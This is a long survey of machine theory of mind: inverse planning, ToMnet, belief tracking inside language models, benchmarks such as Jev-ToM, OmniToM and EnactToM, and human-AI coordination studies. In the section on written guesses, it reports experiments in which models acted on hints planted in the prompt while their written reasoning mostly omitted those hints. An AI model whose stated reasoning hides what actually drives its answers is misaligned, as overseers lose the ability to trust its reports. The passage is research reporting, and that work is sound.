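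The usual formal tool for inferring beliefs and intentions from behaviour is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ordinary POMDP describes someone who has to act over time without seeing everything. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, what the person can observe and how much she values each outcome. Her beliefs are probabilities over the possible states, and she updates them after each observation. In an interactive POMDP, she is also uncertain about another party's beliefs and how that party chooses actions.

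The modeller sets a fixed depth so that the reasoning doesn't go on forever. A level-0 nurse treats the robot as part of her environment. A level-1 robot models a level-0 nurse, as the observer in the food-truck study models the student. A level-2 robot models a nurse who is herself modelling a robot, and it needs this level to predict how she will interpret silence.

The amount of computation grows quickly because each model contains others. Suppose each party considers ten possible models of the other. A level-1 robot has to solve ten planning problems, one for each nurse it considers possible. At level 2, each of those ten nurses considers ten possible robots, which adds a hundred problems, and level 3 adds a thousand more. Each problem can also be hard to solve. According to the 2017 paper by Baker and colleagues, finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, although good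 approximations exist for some problems with millions of states.

Deeper reasoning can also make predictions worse. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, cites simulations in which reasoning about what others think one thinks helped in unpredictable negotiations but hurt in simpler ones. A reasoner who stops at the wrong level can also reach a false conclusion. If the nurse has not thought about the robot's announcements, a level-2 robot may still attribute a subtle inference to her. Gurney proposes that an AI system should first check whether the parties have different information, since otherwise there is nothing to infer. The robot would then skip the calculation whenever the nurse has watched the move. The proposal is theoretical so far.

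### Learning to predict people from examples

Inverse planning requires someone to specify the possible beliefs and goals and the penalty for each action. A neural network can instead learn from examples how agents behave. The best-known system of this kind is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues presented in the 2018 paper *Machine Theory of Mind*.

ToMnet has three networks. The first summarises an agent's character from its past behaviour. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third uses both summaries and the present scene to predict what the agent will do next. ToMnet has no built-in assumption that agents have beliefs or act rationally. It improves its predictions by training on many different agents, and it can then summarise the character of a new one from a few episodes.

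Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of agents, which were simple programs moving around a grid. In their version of the false-belief task, objects sometimes changed places when the agent couldn't see them. ToMnet learned to predict that the agent would still head for the old location. These predictions don't show whether the network represents the agent's belief or has learned a rule about agents that were looking elsewhere.

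A ToMnet for the ward would need records of many nurses in many situations, including some in which supplies were moved while the nurses weren't looking. Simulated agents can produce millions of such records, but a hospital can't. Baker and colleagues made a similar point in 2009 about methods that estimate behaviour from large sets of observed actions. An observer who assumes that people act sensibly can predict what they will do in a building where nobody has watched them before.

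### Language models that write down a guess first

People reveal many of their beliefs in words, which neither the equations above nor ToMnet can process directly. Westby and Riedl built a Bayesian agent for 29 teams of five people who solved a fictional art theft by text chat. The agent kept a separate estimate of what each teammate believed about the culprit and updated it with every message. It had only five adjustable parameters, but the researchers had to label the messages by hand, for instance marking "it might be #4" as a "maybe yes" for the fourth suspect. With its parameters fitted to the data, the agent named the same culprit as the person it was following 75% of the time. A version that ignored what teammates wrote did so 73% of the time, though the full agent fitted the pattern of answers considerably better.

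A language model can read the messages itself. One technique is to have it write down a guess about its partner and then choose an action with that guess in its context. Social Chain-of-Thought is a prompting method of this kind, and van Duijn and colleagues credit it with improving coordination. On the ward, the model might receive a log of who was present and what moved, write that the nurse probably thinks the kit is in A, and then decide what to do.

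Other systems keep several guesses about a person's mental state at once. Thought Tracing generates possible mental states in words and gives each a weight. BIP-ALM uses a language model as part of inverse planning. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, object that such methods need many calls to the model for each question, and that it is hard to tell whether the extra computation makes up for the model misreading the story, losing track of where things are, or reasoning badly about what someone believes.

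To separate these, Yi and colleagues had a language model translate each story into a list of simple actions, such as moving, opening and grabbing. An ordinary program then worked out where everything was after each step and what each character had seen, and the language model used this record to answer the question. The process takes three calls, and it raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 61% to 88% on one set of household stories. Much of the difficulty had been in keeping track of where things were and what each character had seen.

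Yi and colleagues then read through 40 of the remaining errors. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 of them. In the other 27, the record was right but the reasoning was wrong. In one of these, a woman called Karen opens the microwave, sees some chips and leaves them. The model concluded that she was looking for chips. Inverse planning would give the opposite answer, because someone who wanted the chips would probably have taken them.

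A person can read and correct a written guess, but the guess may not determine the action. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints to choose their answers, but their written reasoning mentioned the hints in only a minority of cases. A robot could likewise write that the nurse is mistaken and then act on something else in the log.

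### Beliefs inside language models

Researchers have therefore also looked inside the networks. Earlier probes showed that some models carry information about a character's belief separately from the facts. More recent work has traced how a model connects each belief to the character who holds it.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave several models short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other is doing, Carla knows what is in the cup but not what is in the bottle. They found that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the word "coffee". When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find that the matching drink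 is the second one, then retrieves the word "coffee". The researchers call each such step a lookback.

The researchers' main evidence comes from copying internal activity between two runs of the model, which processes text in a series of layers. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the answer is coffee. The other story uses new drinks and reverses the order, so the answer is tea, the first drink. When the researchers copied activity from a late layer of the other run into the original one, the answer changed to tea. When they copied it from certain earlier layers, the answer changed to beer, which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the earlier activity represents "the first drink" rather than a particular drink.

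If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, the model uses another lookback to retrieve information about him, but exactly what it retrieves is still unclear. The researchers used only stories that the models already answered correctly, so the results explain how the models succeed on simple stories, but not how often.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how models handle sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." They found that the models hold the colour in a general-purpose slot, with nothing to mark it as belief or fact, rather than in separate places for what Anna believes and what is true. Changing the slot's contents altered answers about reality about as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. A separate mechanism, active where the question is asked, selects which colour to read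 out, the believed one or the real one. They found this in three families of models with about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The three models they tested with about three billion parameters couldn't reliably do a related task, working out a character's belief from what she had seen.

A language model can apparently distinguish belief from fact without storing them as two separate entries, as the ward robot does, by sorting them out when asked a question. This may partly explain why models answer questions about beliefs better than they act on them, since no question prompts the model to separate the two when the nurse walks past. That explanation is speculative. The experiments by Steele and colleagues used colours and short templates, and didn't test whether the model predicts what Anna will do.

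*Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system for interpretability research. Attention heads are the components that move information between words, and the system identified some in the Pythia family of models that matter for belief questions. Disabling these heads damaged the model's performance, and they became more important during training as the abilities developed. The system found similar heads in another family, OLMo.

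These representations can be fragile. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work by Bortoletto and colleagues in which a model's representation of the facts stayed fairly stable when the prompt's wording changed, while its representation of a character's belief shifted even when the change was irrelevant. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that alters a model's representation of a partner's belief during a cooperative game to see whether its moves change. Such an experiment would directly test whether the model uses that representation to choose its moves.

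### Data, cost and irrational people

| Approach | What it needs | Where the cost lies | When people act irrationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | Little behavioural data, but a list of possible beliefs, goals and costs | Comparing many explanations and long plans | Mistakes habits for beliefs or goals, unless the list includes habits |
| Interactive POMDP | The same, plus each party's possible models of the other | Multiplies with each level | An error at one level spreads to the levels above |
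| ToMnet | Many recorded episodes with similar agents | Mostly in training | Can learn regular mistakes, if they are in the records |
| Written guess by a language model | A trained model and an account of events in words | Extra model calls for each decision | Can consider habits, but may not act on what it writes |

The most common objection to inverse planning is that people aren't rational. They forget things, act out of habit and get tired. The 2017 food-truck study doesn't answer this objection, because it left out five of its original 78 scenarios as inconsistent with a rational agent.

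The method requires much less than perfect rationality, which partly answers the objection that people often act irrationally. It evaluates an action against the person's own beliefs, so walking to an empty cabinet is rational for a nurse who thinks the kit is there. The softmax rule also allows for mistakes. Much behaviour that looks erratic, such as a woman running back down the street, makes sense once the observer considers that the person may have changed goals or had an errand along the way.

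This reply works for random slips but not for habits, which are systematic. Suppose the nurse has fetched kits from A for years and walks there half the time even when she knows the kit has moved. In the example with the stock screen, the robot put only a 2% chance on her wanting the kit and knowing where it is. If it allows for the habit, that chance rises to about 20%, and the chance that she is mistaken falls from 45% to 37%. A robot that ignores habits therefore overestimates the chance that she has a false belief.

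Adding habits to the list of explanations fixes this case, but someone has to know which habits to add. If the list allows any habit, the robot can explain every action as a habit and learns nothing about beliefs. To tell a habit from a mistaken belief, the robot needs to observe several walks to cabinet A and record what the nurse saw before each one, because a nurse who keeps going to A straight after reading the stock screen isn't doing so out of ignorance. The robot could learn the strength of her habit from those records and use inverse planning for the rest. This needs far less data than learning everything from examples, though the estimate would apply only to her and would go out of date as she got used to the new cabinet.

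## Whether current language models track what others believe

Researchers have tested how often language models get other people's beliefs right, and whether the models act on their inferences, by having them answer questions, predict conversations and work with partners.

### The dispute over the first results

Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief stories, so that none could have been in a model's training data. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human participants on a wider range of tasks. It matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language. But these tasks came from earlier publications, so many of them were probably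 in GPT-4's training data. On ToMBench, a set of questions that Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a story could easily lead a model to a wrong answer. In one classic story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, since she can't see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original story but often failed altered ones like this, still attributing the false belief to someone who could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later traced many of these errors to a failure to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when they stated this in the story, which suggests that the models weren't just repeating the usual ending.

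GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, so neither side's results say much about the models of 2026.

### What it takes to answer questions about a story

Newer models don't always do better on older tests. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 11,117 questions from nine existing benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, averaged 70.9%, while a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6%. The newer model did better on questions about what one person thinks another believes (65% against 56%), but worse on several other sets. The language models had to reply with only an option's label, which may lower the scores of models that do better when they reason at length. Chung and colleagues also removed 50 faulty questions because the story left out an event on which the correct answer depended. An average over such tests is a poor guide to whether models have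 improved.

Yi and colleagues studied what harder tests demand by having the language model answer from a record that an ordinary program kept, as described earlier. They tested this approach on three benchmarks with several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoning alone | With the program's record | People |
|---|---|---|---|
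| One person acting in a house (MMToM-QA) | 69% | 91% | 83% |
| Several people acting and talking (MuMa-ToM) | 59% | 89% | 94% |
| Conversations that people join and leave (FanToM) | 41% | 79% | 88% |

On the household stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 93% of the questions about beliefs without help. It was weaker at working out people's goals, scoring 52% without help and 89% with the record.

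Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these benchmarks mostly for unreliable bookkeeping, not for poor reasoning about beliefs. But the program also records who has seen each object and who has heard each remark, and working that out would normally count as part of theory of mind. A child has to work out what Maxi saw without this help.

Current language models are weak at tracking what others believe when they have to write out all the beliefs themselves. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models list the beliefs of everyone in a story. In the paper's example, Alice puts a ball in a box, then moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also list Bob as believing that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. This is a mistake, because Bob doesn't know that she moved it. A test that only asked where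 Bob would look would not detect this mistake.

The benchmark uses 895 stories from ToMBench, with 22,343 reference statements about facts and beliefs. Nine models produced their own lists of such statements. The score combines how many of a model's statements matched the reference and how many of the reference statements it found. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 62 out of 100. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than what particular characters believed. In a second task, ten models, including GPT-5, labelled the reference statements. They were right only 56% to 75% of the time about whether information was private, shared between some characters or public.

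The score of 62 is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements and GPT-5 judged which ones matched. Claude itself scored only 73 on 21 stories for which people had written the lists. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with another judge, the scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the models' order hardly changed. Comparing how models list beliefs with how they answer ordinary questions about the same stories is more informative. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model, came second of nine at listing beliefs and last at answering the questions. Whether a model answers a question correctly is therefore weak evidence of whether it has the rest of the characters' beliefs right.

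### Forecasting what someone will say

Most of these stories are invented, but *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of real conversations involving counselling, emotional support or persuasion. In one task, models read part of a conversation and chose the correct description of a speaker's state of mind from four options. The descriptions covered beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust. In the other task, models saw only the descriptions and had to choose which of four continuations came next.

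Of the 14 models, Gemini 3 Pro did best by far. It chose the right state of mind at least 97% of the time and the right continuation 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the type of conversation. GPT-5 chose the right state of mind 93% to 95% of the time, but the right continuation only 15% to 17% of the time.

Guessing would give about 25%, so GPT-5 must have systematically preferred some of the wrong continuations. One possible reason is that GPT-4o, an older model, wrote both the wrong continuations and the descriptions of the speaker's state of mind. An invented continuation might fit GPT-4o's description better than what the person really said. Professional checkers often disagreed about these questions, and Yadav and colleagues kept only 54% of them. The remaining questions seem answerable, since a professional counsellor got all of a sample of 20 right. Gemini 3 Pro and an expert co-author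 of the paper each got 80% on the same sample, but 20 questions are too few to tell whether Gemini 3 Pro is as good as an expert.

GPT-5's score on the counselling questions rose from 15% to 95% when the wrong continuations came from unrelated conversations. A model can pass that version by matching topics, so passing it is weak evidence that the model can predict what a person in a certain state of mind will say.

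Gemini 3 Pro might also have memorised the conversations, which are publicly available. To check, Yadav and colleagues changed the descriptions so that none of the continuations fitted, and added "none of the above" as an option. Gemini 3 Pro chose it 80% to 95% of the time, whereas a model relying on memory would have tended to choose the real continuation. This check is weak on its own, because Mistral 24B, a small model that got less than 8% of the original questions right, chose "none of the above" at least 97% of the time, perhaps because it rejects almost any continuation when given that option. Gemini 3 Pro's result is more convincing because it also chose the right continuation when there was one.

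### Knowing a partner's next move and playing badly

Choosing the right continuation only requires prediction. Riemer and colleagues examined whether models also use their predictions when they act. They had models play rock-paper-scissors, the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. The partner either made the same move for all 100 rounds or played tit-for-tat, which responds to the model's earlier moves.

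Some models, including Llama 2 70B from 2023, predicted their partner's moves well in rock-paper-scissors but played almost at random. Llama 2 70B predicted 97% of the fixed partner's moves, yet earned 0.97 points a round less than perfect play. If it had played the best reply to each of its predictions, it would have fallen only 0.05 points a round short of perfect play.

Llama 3 70B, a later model, did better. But even when the researchers told it its partner's next move, it fell 0.24 points a round short of perfect play. A simple program that had to learn both the game and the partner from scratch fell only 0.08 short. At least part of the model's difficulty was therefore in choosing its own move, not in understanding its partner. The model did better when the prompt told it to maximise its points, and better still when the researchers also removed the payoff table. The researchers think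 the models struggle to reason over such long prompts.

Training a model to reason before it answers helped in some games. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, fell only 0.07 points a round short against the fixed partner in rock-paper-scissors, although it correctly predicted just 64% of the partner's moves. Against tit-for-tat partners, it beat the simple program in the Battle of the Sexes but did very badly in the other two games.

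All these models had open weights and came out by early 2025, so the experiments can't show whether the most capable models of 2026 have the same problem. A model can adapt to a player who always chooses rock by counting his moves, so it doesn't need to track his beliefs.

### Agreeing on a word without talking

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a one-round game in which two players see the same four words and win if they choose the same one without communicating. Each player has a profession. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon see the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

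The best choice depends on what the players know about each other. If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it relates to both. If the tailor knows her partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know who she is, she should choose "scalpel", because he has no reason to think of tailoring and can expect her to allow for that. If neither knows who the other is, Rocca and colleagues argue that both should choose "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession.

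Researchers tested 14 models on ten scenarios in which each model played a word-choice game with a copy of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model, chose the expected word nearly every time, both when the two players knew each other's profession and when only one did. When only one player knew, most of the other models agreed on the expected word in just 20% to 30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. When a tailor played with a surgeon who didn't know her profession, the usual mistake was for the tailor to choose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon did know.

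Games in which neither player knew the other were the hardest. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled with them unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most models chose a word related to their own profession. In many failed games, the models' written explanations had correctly described what both players knew.

A model is unlikely to have memorised these games, and no single habit wins under all three conditions. Always choosing the word for one's own profession, for example, never wins. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success is therefore good evidence that it can use what it is told about a partner's knowledge. However, it had the advantages of writing the scenarios itself and playing with a copy that had the same associations. No humans played the games for comparison. Two people who didn't know each other's professions might well settle on "stitches", since it links two of the other words.

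### Working together in a house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task closer to a ward robot's job. Several AI agents share a simulated house and have to move objects or open and close things. Each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. Some can't enter certain rooms, so they depend on others to tell them what is there. At the end, each agent answers questions about what another agent knows, such as whether it thinks the fridge is open.

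An agent could fail at this because it is bad at navigating a house. To rule that out, the researchers first ran each task with all the private information revealed to everyone, and dropped any task that the agents still failed. They then tested seven models, running every task three times. The table gives average success rates for four of the models on a standard set of tasks and a hard set.

| Model | Standard: completed the task | Standard: answered about beliefs | Hard: completed the task | Hard: answered about beliefs |
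|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |

On the hard tasks, all four models were much better at reporting what others knew than at completing the task. Juneja and colleagues emphasise this gap, but not every model showed it on the standard tasks. There, the two Gemini models were better at completing the task than at reporting what others knew, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. Reporting what a partner knows and working with that partner seem to be partly separate abilities, and a model can be better at either one.

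The hard tasks were also designed to be difficult. An AI system wrote them from examples, 90% of which were tasks that GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek V3.2 had failed. The low scores therefore show that such tasks exist, but not how often they would come up in ordinary housework. Still, the Gemini models, which weren't used to choose the examples, did almost as badly as GPT-5.4.

The models were also inconsistent. None of the seven completed any hard task on all three attempts. On the standard set, Gemini Flash completed 70% of the tasks at least once but only 23% every time. The researchers read a sample of failures and attributed 93% of them to poor coordination. Agents withheld information a partner needed, lost track of what a partner could not do, or used up their few messages on the wrong things. Some of this may be poor planning, since an agent can correctly identify what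 its partner is missing and still run out of messages.

Completing one of these tasks is better evidence of functional theory of mind than a good score on a story-based test, because the agent has to get the right information to the right partner. The limit on messages also rules out the simplest shortcut, telling everyone everything.

### Is the ability real?

Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, provide the best evidence that current language models track what others believe. They did well on two unusual tasks that most other models failed, and memorised stories can't easily explain either result. Gemini 3 Pro chose the right continuation in Yadav and colleagues' conversations at least 80% of the time, up from 20% to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, just one generation earlier. Some failures by other models are also weak evidence that they don't understand beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came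 close to human scores on two of Yi and colleagues' benchmarks, and exceeded them on the third, once a program kept the records.

Models' ability to track what others believe seems brittle. They often succeed at one task that involves someone's state of mind and fail at another. GPT-5 could identify a speaker's state of mind but not what the speaker would say next, and agents that completed a household task once often failed it on the next attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a reminder to consider what its partner didn't know, and people won't give it that reminder in the middle of a job.

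For short written stories, the evidence favours the view that current language models track what others believe. Leading models can usually work out what a character believes, even in stories they haven't seen before. Experiments that altered models' internal activity suggest that at least some of them do this by keeping track of who saw what. Given these results, it is no longer plausible that the models are only reciting answers.

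The evidence favours the second view, at least for the models in these experiments. Some of them can act on what a partner knows, but not dependably. The newest models in the two tests that required this were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have released others since. Given the jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, it would be a mistake to assume that the latest models fail in the same way.

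A hospital that wanted to put a language model in charge of the ward robot would learn little from the model's score on the Maxi story. It would do better to run the same few situations many times, including some in which the nurse has already heard about the move, and count how often the robot does the right thing. Yi and colleagues' results also suggest having an ordinary program record who was on the ward during each move.

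## How modelling a partner helps a team work together

The ward robot estimates a 63% chance that the nurse is walking to cabinet A because she wrongly thinks the dressing kit is still there. A model of a partner can help a team member anticipate the partner's next action, take up work the partner has left, notice what the partner doesn't know, choose when to speak, and make its own intention clear through its actions.

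### Anticipating a partner and dividing the work

If the robot expects the nurse to need the dressing kit, it can bring the kit before she asks, but it may guess wrong. If it acts on a 63% estimate, it would bring the kit when she wanted gloves on more than one trip in three.

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested an AI agent that made guesses like this in a computer game, where it and a person process deliveries of documents and books in an office. Only the person can pick up the documents and only the agent can pick up the labels for them, so the agent has to work out which colour label the person needs. In a pilot study, people liked getting the right label without asking. Wrong labels confused and frustrated some of them, including one person who was handling only green documents but kept being offered blue labels. In the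 main experiment, wrong labels did little harm, because people usually sent the agent back with a command or changed their own plans to use the label. A mistake would be much harder to work around if, for example, a robot brought the wrong medicine.

Partners who can predict each other can divide work without discussing it. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) describes how Wu and colleagues modelled this in Overcooked, a game in which players cook and serve dishes together. The model breaks each dish into subtasks, such as picking up an ingredient or putting it in a pot. Each player infers which subtasks the others are doing and picks its own accordingly. Similarly, a ward robot that sees a nurse carrying linen to the beds could restock the cabinets instead.

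Dividing tasks without talking fails when both partners choose at the same moment, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. The partners need a standing rule, or one of them has to act early enough for the other to see and respond.

Teams don't always work better when they discuss how to divide the work. The office agent sometimes suggested that the person do a different job, such as putting books on a rack so that the agent could sort them. People answered only 22 of 140 such suggestions from the most autonomous version of the agent, and several said that the suggestions interrupted their work. One person had already planned to answer the doorbell on the way to a shelf and was annoyed when the agent asked for help with it. With a better model of what that person was doing, the agent would not have asked.

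### Why strong agents can be poor partners

An agent can play a cooperative game very well and still play it badly with people. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) showed this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using agents that learned Overcooked by playing with copies of themselves (self-play). These agents did very well with their copies, but when paired with a model that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

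In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on any habit that works between them. In a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen, two copies might always walk clockwise. A person who walks the other way blocks the agent's path, and the agent has never had to learn how to respond. Self-play has worked much better in chess, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only makes winning easier, than in cooperative games, where a partner's unexpected move can ruin a plan that depended on her.

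People also play much less efficiently than a trained agent. Yu and colleagues recorded people walking to a goal on a grid while avoiding another player. Predictions of their next move based on the assumption that they took the shortest path were right only 45% of the time. A neural network trained on other people's recorded moves was right 79% of the time.

Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains from a human model to the agent adapting to how the person plays. But when they used a planning algorithm instead of a trained agent, a human model helped only if it was an exact model of the planner's partner.

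Training with a variety of artificial partners doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, since they may all have the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup, so all the artificial partners cook onions. A person who dislikes onions may still want to make tomato soup, and the agent spoils her plan. An agent that used inverse planning could treat her long walks to the tomatoes as evidence of what she wants.

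Foreign habits may not fully explain these failures. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes people playing with Carroll and colleagues' agents in the simplest kitchen, where either player can do every step alone. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents often stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Even the agents trained with a human model had such problems. The agents could still do everything the next soup required, so they may have had too little experience of the situations that people create.

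### Noticing what the partner does not know

The robot can notice that the nurse is wrong about the kit, but it may also have caused her mistake. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) point out that a robot can create a false belief by acting while a colleague is away. They extended a planning program so that a robot can anticipate this instead of correcting the belief afterwards. On the ward, a robot with such a planner could leave the kit where it is until the nurse gets back. It needn't prevent false beliefs that don't affect her work, such as thinking there are forty pairs of gloves when there are thirty-eight.

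Keeping track of what each teammate knows is harder in a larger team. In the art-theft task that Westby and Riedl used, each of the 145 people in the 29 teams began with one clue that the whole team had and one that nobody else had.

To decide what to pass on, their Bayesian agent compares the beliefs of the person it follows with its estimate of what each teammate believes. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

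D = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the probability that the agent gives suspect *i* on behalf of its own person, *p*ᵢ is the probability it thinks the teammate gives that suspect, and the sum runs over the five suspects. Suppose the agent puts 90% on suspect 4 and splits the rest evenly, but thinks a teammate considers all five equally likely. The gap is about 1.15. If a message would move the teammate to 60% on suspect 4 and 10% on each of the others, the gap would fall to about 0.23. The agent picks the message that would leave the smallest gap, and sends nothing if no message would reduce it.

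Westby and Riedl tested the messages only in a simulation based on the recorded chats, so no person received one. They reported the results as percentages of correct answers about the culprit.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people in the experiment | 66.2% |
| The agents, without sending messages | 77.2% |
| The agents, after sending each other random messages | 79.0% |
| The agents, after choosing what to tell whom | 82.1% |

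The agents beat the people by 16 percentage points, but 11 of those came from combining the clues better, before they sent any messages. Choosing messages carefully added only about three points over sending random ones. Westby and Riedl had tuned the agents' settings to get the most correct answers on these same teams, which probably inflated the results.

Real teams might gain less, because people often underused what their teammates told them, especially when it was vague. People also did worse when they had more teammates to talk to, while the agents did best in the positions with the most contacts. But this suggests that people most need help in those positions.

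### When to speak

The robot has to decide whether to warn the nurse while she is still walking to cabinet A. Suppose a spoken warning costs her 5 seconds, because she has to stop and listen, and saves her 60 seconds if she holds the false belief. If *p* is the probability that she does, then:

expected gain from speaking = 60*p* − 5 seconds

With *p* at 0.63, the expected gain is about 33 seconds, so the robot should speak. The gain is zero when *p* is 5 ÷ 60, or about 0.08. Below that, the robot should stay silent, for example if it saw her read the stock screen on her way back.

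Since the break-even point is so low, the robot doesn't need a very accurate model of her here. It should speak whether the probability is 20% or 90%. If it knew for certain what she believed, it could avoid the 37% of warnings that she doesn't need, but this would save only about two seconds on average.

The model matters much more when interruptions waste a lot of time. Suppose the nurse is counting tablets as she walks, and a warning would make her lose count and waste 45 seconds. The break-even probability rises to 0.75, so at 0.63 the robot should stay silent. If it knew what she believed, it could speak only when she was mistaken, which would save her 15 seconds each time and between nine and ten seconds on average.

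The calculation also holds only if the nurse listens. If she takes in only a quarter of the warnings but loses 5 seconds to each, the expected gain at 0.63 falls to about 4.5 seconds and the break-even probability rises to about 0.33. Warnings given when the probability is just above 8% will be wrong about nine times in ten, and she may learn to ignore the robot. The robot therefore has to weigh the gain from one warning against its effect on how she treats later ones.

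People ignored the agent in the office game when it spoke too often. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* compared five versions of the agent. Ten people played three eight-minute rounds with each. The agent with no autonomy only followed commands. With low autonomy, it asked what to do whenever it saw a reason to change jobs. With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for approval, and with high autonomy, it usually acted first and then told the person. The adaptive agent switched between these levels. For example, if it was confident about which label the person needed, it brought the label, and otherwise it asked.

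| Agent's autonomy | Average team score | Average number of commands from the person | Rated intelligent (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Low | 197 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | 203 | 19 | 2.6 |
| High | 211 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | 220 | 17.5 | 3.6 |

The low-autonomy agent produced 2,181 questions over 30 rounds, or about one every seven seconds, and people reacted to only 27% of them. Many said they had missed the questions because they were concentrating on their own work.

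The adaptive agent's team scored highest, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. Its higher intelligence rating was significant only compared with the agent that had no autonomy. Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the adaptive agent than with the agents of no, low or moderate autonomy, but the high-autonomy agent had the same advantage. This advantage probably comes more from answering the door without asking than from understanding the person.

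The study also can't isolate the benefit of partner modelling, because the adaptive agent considered more than what the person could see and needed. It took into account its confidence, the consequences of failure and whether it or the person was better at a job. To measure what the partner model contributes, researchers would have to compare this agent with one that used all the same rules except those about the person.

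### Acting so that the partner can read one's intention

The nurse is also trying to predict the robot, and the robot can make this easier or harder. Suppose two jobs need doing and she is closer to one of them. A robot that models only her usual behaviour will predict that she will take the closer job, so it will go to the other. But if she avoids whichever job the robot is heading for, it can choose the job that lets the team finish fastest and move towards it in a way that makes its choice obvious. To do this, it needs to model what she thinks it intends to do.

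Yu and colleagues tested whether modelling a partner helps a team work together. A person and an agent moved around an eight-by-eight grid without communicating. The grid had two stars and two triangles, and each player could reach one star and one triangle. The pair scored if both reached stars or both reached triangles within 20 moves without colliding. Nobody told them which shape to choose, so each had to infer the other's choice from its movements.

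In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five types of agent. One type had trained by self-play, and two had trained with varied populations of artificial partners. The fourth, Behavior-AI, had trained with a model of how people move, learned from recorded games. This model ignored what the agent seemed to be doing. The fifth, Belief-AI, had trained with a simulated person who watched the agent, used Bayes' rule to infer its goal, and took that goal into account. The simulated person also assumed that the agent moved as imperfectly as people do.

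Teams with Belief-AI did significantly better than all the others, and teams with the self-play agent did worst. Yu and colleagues had also run a simpler game with 300 people, in which the two players moved on separate grids and couldn't collide. In that game, the researchers compared only the self-play agent, Behavior-AI and Belief-AI, and Belief-AI again did best.

In one layout, Belief-AI moved upwards to signal that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. The self-play agent moved downwards, which left its goal unclear, and only 5 of 13 people matched it. In another layout, most of the agents stayed still until the person showed a clear preference. The self-play agent did about as well as Belief-AI there, because following the person made signalling unnecessary.

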